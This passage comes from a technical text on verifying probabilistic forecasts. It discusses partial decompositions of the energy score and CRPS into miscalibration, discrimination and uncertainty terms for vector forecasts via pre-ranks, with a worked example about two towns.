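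No one appears to have published an estimate of the full split for vector forecasts that vary from case to case, but two partial measurements are possible. Gruber and Buettner's result on recalibration also holds for vectors. For instance, if an evaluator widens every forecast by the same factor, the change in the mean energy score equals the change in the full MCB.

She can also split the CRPS of a pre-rank, since a pre-rank is a numerical outcome with its own forecast distribution. For the average of the two towns, the CRPS is 0.3125, with an MCB of 0.0625, a DSC of zero and a UNC of 0.25. The pre-rank must not depend on the forecast, or UNC would no longer depend only on the outcomes. This excludes the forecast density and the new pre-rank of Laajil and colleagues, but allows single coordinates, averages and variances.
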